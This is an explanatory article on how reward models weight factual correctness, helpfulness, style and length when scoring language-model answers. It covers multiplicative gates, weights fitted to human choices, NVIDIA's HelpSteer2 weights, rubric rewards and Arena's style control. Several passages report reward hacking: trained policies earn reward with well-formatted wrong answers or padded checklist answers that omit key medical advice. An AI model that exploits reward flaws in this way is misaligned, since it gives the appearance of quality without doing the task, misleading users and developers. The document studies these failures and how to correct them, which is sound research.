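Penalizing length alone can make another bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model on a reward model's scores minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter but more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. In terms of the Canberra example, the penalty counteracted the weight on length but not the weight on style.

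### Multiplying by the fact score

In a sum, a lead on one feature can always make up for a deficit on another. Multiplication limits this. Suppose the fact score multiplies the sum of the other three terms:

r = facts × (2 × helpfulness + 1 × style + 3 × length)

"Canberra." then gets 1.0 × (1.2 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 1.9. The paragraph gets 0.2 × (1.4 + 0.9 + 2.7) = 1.0, since it keeps only a fifth of the credit for its length and polish. The difference of 0.9 gives "Canberra." a 0.71 probability of being preferred, though the length weight is still 3.

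Developers often use a stricter version, called a gate, which withholds some or all of the reward from an answer that fails a key test. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to earn points for good formatting while getting problems wrong. It recommends multiplying the format points by correctness instead of adding them, so a neat wrong answer scores as badly as a messy one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

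*StructReward* (2026) mixes the two approaches. It adds 0.10 for correct formatting and 0.25 for a correct final answer, and it multiplies the credit for good intermediate steps by 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.10 and a right one earns at least 0.25, so better presentation can't make a wrong answer outscore a right one.

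The next table compares four rules with the length weight set to 3. The gate gives an answer zero reward if its fact score is below 0.5 and otherwise uses the plain sum.

| Rule | A's probability if the scorer catches B's error (facts 0.2) | A's probability if the scorer misses it (facts 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Length score capped at 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Fact score multiplies the rest | 0.71 | 0.11 |
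| Gate on facts | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The gate looks best by far when the scorer catches the error in the longer answer. When the scorer misses it, the gate looks no better than the plain sum, and "Canberra." loses under every rule.

Multiplying by the fact score does not reduce a longer answer's advantage when both answers are equally correct. If the paragraph had named Canberra and earned 1.0 for facts, it would beat the one-word answer by 5.0 to 1.9, the same margin as in the plain sum. Facts also count for less when the answers are short. "Canberra." beats "Sydney." (with a fact score of 0) by 1.9 points under the multiplicative rule and by 3 under the sum, because short answers have little helpfulness, style or length for the fact score to multiply.

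Under this rule, adding the same constant inside both brackets can also change which answer wins, whereas adding it to both final rewards can't. If a developer subtracts a fixed penalty of 3 inside each bracket, "Canberra." scores −1.1 and the paragraph scores 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. The paragraph now wins because its low fact score shrinks its positive bracket but can't make it negative. The rule is safe only if the bracket can't go negative.

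*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared adding a brevity bonus to the reward with multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as answers get longer. An added bonus lets a model raise its reward by writing less, whether or not it solves the problem. In the experiments, the added bonus led to much shorter answers and worse performance at every strength tested, while the multiplier kept performance stable. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a related result. When wrong answers could also receive a brevity bonus, short wrong answers and long correct ones received similar rewards, and the model became both less accurate and more verbose than when only correct answers could receive the bonus.

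The most direct evidence that summing is itself a problem comes from medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit the key advice, name one more relevant item, and receive a higher reward.

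The researchers then trained models on different versions of the reward and scored them on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and the model trained on the weighted sum scored 26.0. Cutting answer length by 42% raised the score only to 27.1, and changing the weights lowered it slightly to 25.3. When the researchers kept the reward's criteria word for word but grouped them, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of its criteria, the score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit in a rewritten version of the rubric, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary.

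Changing how scores combine doesn't always help, though. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed, and varied the weights and whether the criteria formed a flat list or a hierarchy. Neither change gave a consistent improvement, and the paper concluded that the quality of the criteria matters more. This is compatible with the medical study, where reweighting didn't help either, but it helped to stop easy criteria from making up for a missed hard one.

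### When the longer answer deserves to win

The Canberra question has a one-word answer, so any points the reward model gives for length are a mistake. But most questions need more than one word. Suppose the user asks how to get from Sydney to Canberra without a car. One answer is "Take the train." The other compares the train, the coach and the plane, with journey times, but quotes an out-of-date fare for the coach. Most people would want the second answer, despite the error.

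Suppose a strict scorer gives any answer with an error 0.2 for facts, the same score as the paragraph about Sydney. The longer answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.7 for style and 0.9 for length, while "Take the train." scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. With the length weight at 3, the plain sum prefers the longer answer with a probability of 0.79. With the cap, this falls to 0.52. The multiplicative rule prefers "Take the train." with a probability of 0.61, and a gate at 0.5 picks it almost every time. Multipliers and gates therefore need a scorer that penalizes a wrong fare less than a wrong capital.

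Factual accuracy scores also favour answers that say little, because an answer with two claims has fewer chances to be wrong than one with twenty. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), researchers had a model answer 50 questions from supplied documents in one short sentence, in a neutral style or in detail, then scored how well the documents supported each answer. The short answers scored higher than the detailed ones, but the order reversed once the researchers controlled for length. They attributed the short answers' apparent advantage to having fewer claims to check. A developer who multiplied a reward by that raw score would reward brevity as if it were accuracy.

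Checklists have the opposite tendency, because a long answer has more chances to meet each criterion. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated this effect by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers, then adjusted the scores of ten models for length. Long answers had earned some extra points on real-world cases, but the adjustment didn't change the models' ranking there, so length didn't explain why the best models scored highest.

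Capping the length score can cause a different error. Suppose one plan for a week in Canberra covers three days and another covers all seven, but the scorer misses the difference and gives both the same scores for facts and helpfulness. The three-day plan scores slightly higher on style (0.8 against 0.7) and lower on length (0.5 against 0.9). With a length weight of 3, the plain sum gives the seven-day plan a 0.75 probability of being preferred. Capping length scores at 0.5 removes the length difference, and the three-day plan wins narrowly, with a probability of 0.52. The cap does harm here because length was the only feature that reflected completeness. If the helpfulness score had reflected the missing days, the cap would have done little harm.

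Fixed length limits lower scores most on hard problems. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that cut answers off at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The limits made almost no difference on a set of standard maths problems. On harder competition problems, the score fell from 41.0 to 32.5 with the tighter limit and to 34.8 with the looser one. Their method compares each answer's length with the average for the same prompt, so it allows longer answers to hard problems. It scored 44.0 with about a third fewer tokens than ordinary training.

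Comparing answers within a group can still penalize long correct answers when the problem is easy. *Think Twice* (2026) analyses a reward that gives 1 to a correct answer, 0.5 to a correct answer longer than the median correct one, and 0 to a wrong answer. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct, six of them short and six long. The average reward is 9/16, or about 0.56, so training makes all six long correct answers less likely, however good their reasoning. This happens whenever more than two-thirds of the answers are correct.

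Ignoring length altogether can also make a reward model less accurate. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) split a dataset of human choices between answers into pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. An ordinary reward model got 19% of the first group wrong and 64% of the second. Two established methods for removing the influence of length cut the errors on the second group to between 37% and 39%, but raised those on the first to about 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with one method and 58% with the other.

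Bu and colleagues then trained a model in which the prompt determines how much length counts. It got 30% of the first group and 47% of the second wrong. Its overall accuracy was 63%, only one point higher than the ordinary model's, but its errors were more evenly spread between the groups. These figures treat people's choices as correct, though people may choose a longer answer for its length alone. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the weaker of two legal documents to make it the longer one, and lawyers' preference for the better document fell from 70% to 44%. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the change was bias and how much was due to useful extra analysis.

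## Where do the weights come from?

The weights in the Canberra example are made up. In a real reward model, how the developer gets the weights affects what they mean. A weight tuned to do well on a benchmark is weak evidence of how many people would prefer an answer. An algorithm can instead fit the weights to people's choices, but a weight fitted this way may partly reflect something the formula doesn't measure.

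### Weights that developers choose

NVIDIA has published unusually full details of its weights. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US-based annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and at least three people rated each answer. Helpfulness was overall quality, and correctness was accuracy without leaving out anything necessary. Coherence was clarity and consistency, complexity was how much expertise the language suggested, and verbosity was length and detail relative to what the prompt asked for. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the five ratings.

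The reward is the sum of the predicted ratings, each multiplied by a weight. The weights differ between the model with 70 billion parameters and the one with 340 billion. The larger model's weights also appear on the model card (the public description) of NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*.

| Attribute | 70B model, when training a language model | 70B model, when scoring a benchmark | 340B model |
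|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | none | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | none | −0.4 | −0.33 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA chose the weights, including 0.74 for correctness, by searching for the values that did best on RewardBench. This benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better answer the higher reward.

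The weights therefore depend on what is in RewardBench. Its overall score is the average of four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety (where the better answer to a dangerous request is a refusal) and reasoning, which covers maths and code. GPT-4 rather than a person picked the better answer in some of the harder chat pairs. A benchmark of only trivia questions or only condolence letters would probably have led to different weights. The researchers also searched for the weights on the same benchmark they report as their test, which inflates the 340B model's accuracy of 92.0%. The effect is probably small, since they tuned only five numbers on nearly 3,000 pairs.

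### Two answers under NVIDIA's weights

Suppose the 340B model rates two answers to the same prompt. Answer A is short and correct, while Answer B is long, sounds more expert and gets most of its facts wrong.

| Attribute | Weight | Rating of A | Rating of B | Contribution to A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 4 | 1 | +2.22 |
| Coherence | 0.46 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
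| Complexity | 0.47 | 1 | 3 | −0.94 |
| Verbosity | −0.33 | 1 | 4 | +0.99 |
| Total reward | | 5.84 | 3.57 | +2.27 |

A wins comfortably, and would still lead by 1.28 if the verbosity weight were zero. B scores 3 points higher than A on verbosity, so B would win only if NVIDIA's verbosity weight, which is negative, were raised above 1.28/3, or about +0.43.

B gains 0.94 for its extra complexity and loses 0.99 for its extra verbosity, so the two nearly cancel. An answer that scores one point higher on both gains 0.14 in total, so these weights penalize added length only when the answer doesn't also sound more expert.

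The annotators' instructions include a pair much like the Canberra one. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No" and the other says the same thing in a full sentence. The instructions give "No" a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a 0 for complexity and verbosity. They give the sentence a 3 for helpfulness, a 4 for correctness and coherence, a 1 for complexity and a 2 for verbosity. With the 340B weights, "No" scores 6.00 and the sentence scores 5.51. Without the verbosity penalty, the sentence would win, 6.17 to 6.00, because it gains more for complexity than it loses for helpfulness.

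The search for weights checked only which answer got the higher reward, so the scale of the weights is arbitrary. The sigmoid turns the difference of 2.27 between A and B into a probability of 91%, but that figure depends on the scale, so it doesn't show that 91% of people would prefer A. To get a meaningful probability, a developer would have to collect people's choices and fit at least one more number, a multiplier for the whole total.

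### Weights learned from comparisons

When an algorithm fits the weights to people's choices, it can set their scale as well as their ratios. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison it computes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid gives the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. With the illustrative weights, the model gives "Canberra." a 79% chance of being preferred to the paragraph about Sydney. The loss is 0.24 if the rater picks "Canberra." and 1.54 if the rater picks the paragraph.

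The algorithm then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of −log sigmoid(z) is −(1 − sigmoid(z)), and a change in a weight changes z by the gap between the two answers' scores on that feature. Combining the two gives the update:

new weight = old weight + step size × (1 − p) × (chosen score − rejected score)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1.

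| Feature | Weight before | After a rater picks "Canberra." | After a rater picks the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 3 | 3.017 | 2.937 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 1.998 | 2.008 |
| Style | 1 | 0.989 | 1.039 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.483 | 0.563 |

When a rater picks the answer the model rated less likely, every weight moves 3.7 times as far as when the rater picks the likelier one. If 79% of raters pick "Canberra.", the many small updates in one direction and the few large updates in the other cancel out, and on average the weights stop moving. If more than 79% pick it, the weight on facts keeps rising until the predicted share matches. Weights fitted this way therefore produce log-odds, while weights from NVIDIA's benchmark search don't.

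The update doesn't depend on the rater's reasons. A rater who picked the Sydney paragraph only for its tone would still lower the weight on facts and raise the weight on length, because the answers differ on those features too. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on each criterion show which answer is better overall, but a choice between two answers doesn't show which criteria each one met. An algorithm can separate the weights only if it is trained on many pairs that differ in different ways.

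Raters can give a bit more information by saying how strongly they prefer an answer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up from NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. A "much better" rating then moves the weights three times as far as a "slightly better" one. A neural reward model trained this way scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% with the ordinary loss.

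### What a fitted weight on length means

Suppose two answers differ only in length, and people pick the longer one 60% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, so length must contribute 0.405 to the reward difference. In the Canberra example the length scores differ by 0.8, so the weight would be 0.405/0.8, or about 0.51. Using the illustrative length weight of 0.5 therefore amounts to assuming that about 60% of people would choose the longer of two equally good answers.

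Estimating such a weight takes many comparisons. A 60% win rate over 100 comparisons is consistent with a true contribution of about 0 to 0.8. With 10,000 comparisons, the range narrows to about 0.37 to 0.45.

Answers in real data almost always differ in more than length, which causes a larger problem. Suppose people care only about completeness, which the formula doesn't measure. They choose the more complete answer 73% of the time (a contribution of 1 to the log-odds), and that answer is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. The longer answer then wins about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27), and an algorithm given only the answers' lengths assigns length a contribution of 0.57.

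Statisticians call this confounding. The weight correctly predicts the data it came from, since longer answers win 64% of those comparisons. But the model will also predict that an answer padded with empty sentences beats the unpadded version 64% of the time, even though people would be indifferent between them.

If the developer adds a perfect measure of completeness, the algorithm gives it a contribution of 1 and length's contribution falls to zero. An imperfect measure helps much less. If a scorer identifies the more complete answer in 80% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, then the scorer and length are equally good clues, and the algorithm gives each a contribution of 0.43. Length keeps three-quarters of its undeserved contribution, even though the formula now has a feature for completeness, the quality people care about.

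The same thing can happen to factual correctness. If the scorer misses many errors, part of the credit for correctness goes to other traits that correct answers tend to share, which might be length in some datasets and a careful tone in others.

### The compositional preference model

Go and colleagues fitted the 14 weights in their compositional preference model to the differences in scores between the two replies in each pair. The weight on length came out positive even though the model already included helpfulness, specificity and "enough detail". The fit can't show whether people like length for its own sake or whether length stands in for something the other 13 features missed.

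The formula also has a feature for whether the reply is too long, where a high score means it isn't. Its weight is 0.016 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer and 0.081 with the smaller Flan-T5. The weight on length itself is 0.101 with GPT-3.5 and 0.075 with Flan-T5. Two of the 14 weights therefore have opposite effects on a long reply's score, and looking at only one would give the wrong idea of how the formula treats length.

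When Flan-T5 replaced GPT-3.5, other weights shifted along with the one on helpfulness. The weight on readability went from 0.184 to −0.120, and the weight on taking the user's context into account went from 0.043 to 0.420, the largest in the formula. The weight on "enough detail" changed much less, from 0.235 to 0.244.

The total reward can be stable even when the individual weights are not. Go and colleagues fitted two formulas to separate sets of comparisons and checked whether both gave similar rewards to the same answers. About 500 comparisons were enough for the formulas to agree closely, while conventional neural reward models still disagreed noticeably, especially with little data. The formula has only 14 numbers to adjust, so it is less able to fit chance patterns in its training set.

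This also made the formula harder to exploit. The researchers used an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards, trained other models to imitate its choices, and used each imitation to pick the best of a growing number of answers. As the number grew, the compositional model's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true rewards (with Flan-T5 as scorer), compared with 0.67 for a conventional model of the same size.

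Adding more features didn't always help. When the researchers used helpfulness alone to pick the best of 16 answers, Claude 2, acting as the judge, preferred the pick to a random answer 71% of the time. Using six features raised this to 75%, and using all 14 gave 74%. These differences are close to the experiment's noise, but they suggest that a single broad rating captures most of the useful information in the other features.

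A more recent formula takes its features from people's choices instead of a fixed list. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. A language model read batches of these choices and proposed features that might explain them. The researchers then fitted a weight to each of the 12 features left after duplicates were merged. The formula correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people whose data was not used to build it. A language model asked directly which answer the person would prefer was right 59.6% of the time, and existing neural reward models averaged 58.8%.

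The researchers trained and tested the formula on only 291 pairs, all with strong preferences. When ten people repeated their comparisons three days later, they made the same choice in 74% of the cases where their original preference was strong, so a better formula may gain little.

### Features that overlap

Weights are hard to estimate when two features measure nearly the same thing. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. If a developer fitted weights to both, shifting some weight from one to the other would hardly change any answer's total, so the developer could learn a lot from people's choices about the sum of the two weights, but very little about how to divide it.

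A correlation of 0.943 between the two features multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − 0.943²), or about 9. The developer would need about nine times as many comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as if the features were unrelated. This assumes that the gaps between paired answers are as correlated as the ratings themselves. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so their effects are easy to separate and the variance grows by well under 1%.

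NVIDIA's searches gave helpfulness a weight of 0.65 for the 70B model and 0.3 for the 340B model, though both used the same ratings and the same benchmark. The other weights differed by no more than 0.08. Some of this could come from differences in how the two models predict ratings, but the helpfulness weight may also have changed because helpfulness is a broad rating that overlaps with correctness, which we would expect to make its weight unstable.

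A correlation near zero doesn't mean a weight near zero. Verbosity rises very slightly with helpfulness in these ratings, yet its weight in the formula is negative. Complexity and correctness already account for whatever is good about a long answer, so the weight on verbosity reflects only the remaining effect of length.

The correlation between length and quality also depends on the dataset. In the first HelpSteer dataset, where answers averaged about 500 characters, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26. In HelpSteer2, where answers were three times as long, it was 0.06. Wang, Dong and colleagues took the drop as a sign that their annotators were less swayed by length, but the answers also came from stronger models, whose short answers may have been better. Either way, weights fitted to the first dataset would probably have rewarded length more than weights fitted to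 the second.

Developers usually deal with overlap by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. This makes the fit more stable, but the form of the penalty affects how the weight is divided between overlapping features. Suppose two features always move together and should have a total weight of 0.4. A penalty on the squares of the weights is 0.4² = 0.16 if one feature gets all the weight and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 if they share it equally, so the algorithm splits it evenly. A penalty on the absolute sizes is 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the split. Go and colleagues tried both forms and kept whichever predicted best. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used squares.

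### Weights that change with the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, rates each answer on 19 attributes. A small network sets the weights on those ratings from the prompt alone, so two answers to the same prompt share the same weights. Each answer's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.

The researchers trained the small network on people's choices with the same loss as before and kept the attribute ratings fixed. Each comparison updates the network's parameters rather than one global weight, so a choice about a maths problem mostly affects the weights for prompts that look like maths problems.

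The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which makes them easy to read as shares. But this also makes each reward an average of ratings, so gaps between answers can be too small to produce confident probabilities, and the researchers had to fit an extra multiplier, which started at 100. The network also can't penalize verbosity with a negative weight like NVIDIA's −0.33, so the researchers removed each rating's correlation with verbosity before weighting the ratings.

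ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. A conventional reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and NVIDIA's 340B model scored 89.3 on the same version of the benchmark. The researchers did not report results for a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much from the 19 ratings. Adapting the weights also doesn't remove confounding. If the better essays in the training data tend to be longer, the network can learn to favour ratings that go with length for essay requests.

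### Training on helpfulness alone

NVIDIA's researchers later found that they could do without the weighted sum. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one reward model to predict all five HelpSteer2 ratings and another to predict only helpfulness, both starting from the same 70B language model. On RewardBench the helpfulness model scored 93.0% and the five-attribute model 92.4%, though the five-attribute model was slightly ahead on the harder chat pairs, 85.5% to 84.2%. Convenience is therefore as much a reason as accuracy to predict only helpfulness. The helpfulness model gives one number directly, so the developer doesn't have to choose weights or worry that the five ratings conflict.

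This works because the annotators' instructions define helpfulness as an overall quality rating, so each annotator weighs the facts against the presentation when giving it. Those weights are in the annotators' heads, and a developer has to infer them from the ratings or choices people make.

The researchers then continued training the helpfulness model on comparisons, which raised its score to 93.7%. Comparisons added information that the ratings had missed. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

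The change also made the model's output somewhat harder to interpret. A developer can tell from five ratings, each roughly between 0 and 4, that an answer is verbose without being complex. After training on comparisons and one further adjustment, the final model's rewards on the benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and each is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same prompt.

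### Rubric weights in 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems replace a fixed set of attributes with a rubric written for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has its own weight, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the standard formula, which adds the weights of the criteria the answer meets, including negative weights for things it should have avoided, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and sets any negative result to 0.

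For the question about Australia's capital, a rubric might give 5 points for naming Canberra, 2 for useful context, 1 for readable prose and −4 for a false claim about the capital. The answer "Canberra." meets only the first criterion and gets 5 of the 8 possible points, or 0.63. The paragraph about Sydney gets 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, which is raised to 0, the minimum score. Without the penalty criterion it would get 3/8, or 0.38. A paragraph with three more penalized errors would also get 0, so training would not steer the policy toward the less bad one.

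The weights may come from the people who design the rubric, from preference data, from correlations among the criteria or from adjustments during training, according to Fan and colleagues' summary of the field. Designers often set the weights by a simple rule. For example, the rubrics in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* either list a weight for each criterion or divide the criteria into hard and soft, with a fixed weight for each type.

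Language models now set many of the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a model picks the more important criterion from each pair, and the method revises inconsistent comparisons and turns the results into weights. These weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of criteria, from 45 for ten criteria to 190 for twenty. The researchers also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

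This seems to conflict with *From Structure to Validity*, which found no consistent gain from changing the weights. But that study's flat rubrics already had weights, because the model that wrote them rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. The two results are consistent if rough weights are better than none and refining them further adds little.

A rubric can favor long answers through its criteria as well as its weights. It tends to list many things an answer should contain and few it should avoid, because nobody can list every way of going wrong, and this adds to the advantage that long answers have on any checklist. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instructs the judge to raise the weight on each thing to avoid until breaking that rule loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by meeting more of the other criteria. If an answer could meet three extra criteria worth 2 points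 each, a rule against padding needs a weight of at least 6. A language model does this break-even calculation for each rubric.

Other methods change the weights while the policy is training, and *MatrixReward* (2026) describes several. One, POW3R, shifts weight between criteria according to how much the policy's current answers differ on them. Another reduces the influence of goals that the policy has nearly met. A criterion that every answer meets can't affect any comparison, which is a reason to move its weight elsewhere. But the resulting weights reflect what the policy can still improve, which may have little to do with how much anyone cares about each criterion.

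There is little evidence that adjusting the weights during training helps. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared equal weights with two adjustment methods. One raises the weight on whatever the policy does worst, and the other raises it on whatever has recently improved most. For a small Qwen model, the average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence was 78.9 with equal weights, 78.7 with the first method and 78.9 with the second, up from 57.9 before training.

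In the same study, however, equal weights on accuracy, format and length led the policy to give some wrong answers that earned full marks for format and length. Such an answer gets two-thirds of the maximum reward, twice as much as a correct answer that fails on format and length.

Developers also still set weights by hand. *PoEM* (2026), which tries to predict the outcome of training from existing policies, takes only the helpfulness and safety ratings from ArmoRM and combines them in fixed shares of 50/50, 75/25 or 25/75. It doesn't use the ArmoRM network that adapts the weights to each prompt.

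Some recent systems have no explicit weights. One version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives the judge the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and asks for a single score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to use it to choose between two answers. Both models are rewarded when the choice matches the recorded preference. A developer can read the rubric and the judge's reasoning, but neither contains a number for how much length counted relative to facts, so the developer has to find that out by testing.

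## What do people's own choices reward?

Researchers can ask people which features matter to them, which gives stated weights, or fit a regression to their choices and ratings, which gives revealed weights. Stated and revealed weights often differ.

### What people say and what they rate highly

Chen and colleagues compared stated and revealed weights in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. In each of a handful of conversations, up to four models then answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

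Survey participants gave helpfulness an average importance of 89.6 and factuality 88.7, well above creativity (69.8) and reflecting their own values (54.2). The survey didn't ask about length, but of the twelve features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, and after adjusting for which model wrote each one, an answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93. For scale, the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart.

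The study had no direct measure of truth, so it doesn't show that people care more about length than truth. It estimated how factual and informative an answer was by counting numbers and capitalised words, so a wrong date scored as well as a right one. This count was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was. They perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but nobody checked whether those answers were.

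Stated importance and revealed weight also measure different things, because raters can only reward qualities they notice. Someone who sincerely rates the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100 but doesn't know the capital of Australia may still prefer the paragraph about Sydney to "Canberra."

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They found almost no link when they used the text-based stand-ins, an average of 0.08 rating points. The figure rose to 0.93 when they instead measured each quality by how well other participants thought a model did on it. Part of the gap between what people say they value and what they reward therefore comes from how researchers measure the qualities.

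Requests in people's own words were more informative about length, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. The weight on length also varied a lot between people, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of each person's own spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. But the median participant held only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. The researchers' model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly without personal information, and adding it raised that share by at most 0.13 percentage points.

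### Arena's style control

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, using visitors' votes between two anonymous answers to their own prompts. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for three kinds of formatting (headers, lists and bold text):

P(A wins) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + Σ style coefficient × style difference)

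Fitting the models' strengths together with the style differences between the two answers gives each model a strength adjusted for how it presents its answers.

The length term isn't a raw count. It is the difference in tokens divided by the total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

On this measure, a 20-token gap counts as about 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Counted in words, "Canberra." and the 41-word paragraph about Sydney differ by 0.95. The measure can't go above 1, so it limits how much an answer can gain from length, whereas a fixed weight per word sets no limit.

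After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of the conversation into one of five tones.

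| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 |
| Headers | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 |

The post gives no units for these coefficients. According to *What Wins a Vote?*, Arena standardises the relative difference, which would make each coefficient the change in log-odds for one standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer has 27% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance against an otherwise equal rival. An increase of one standard deviation in headers gives a 50.7% chance. If the coefficient instead applies to the relative difference itself, length can raise the chance to at most 56%, because that difference never exceeds 1.

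After the new adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7, which has a plainer tone, rose. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54%. The researchers suspect that some users who preferred the negative answers had asked the chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me". A weight on tone averaged over all prompts would not reflect such differences between prompts.

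### More votes, smaller effects

*What Wins a Vote?* analysed 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, and estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, or a 52% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Bold text raised the odds by 11.0%, and a more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%.

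These estimates depend heavily on which other features the regression includes, because longer answers contain more headings, lists and bold text. Bold text by itself raised the odds by 27.0%. Adding the other formatting features cut this increase to 19.0%. On a slightly smaller set of votes, adding length and language cut the increase from 20.4% to 11.0%.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. The comparison with outside benchmarks didn't show that removing the influence of length and formatting brought the ranking closer to independent measures of ability. It should have done so if length and formatting were only distractions.

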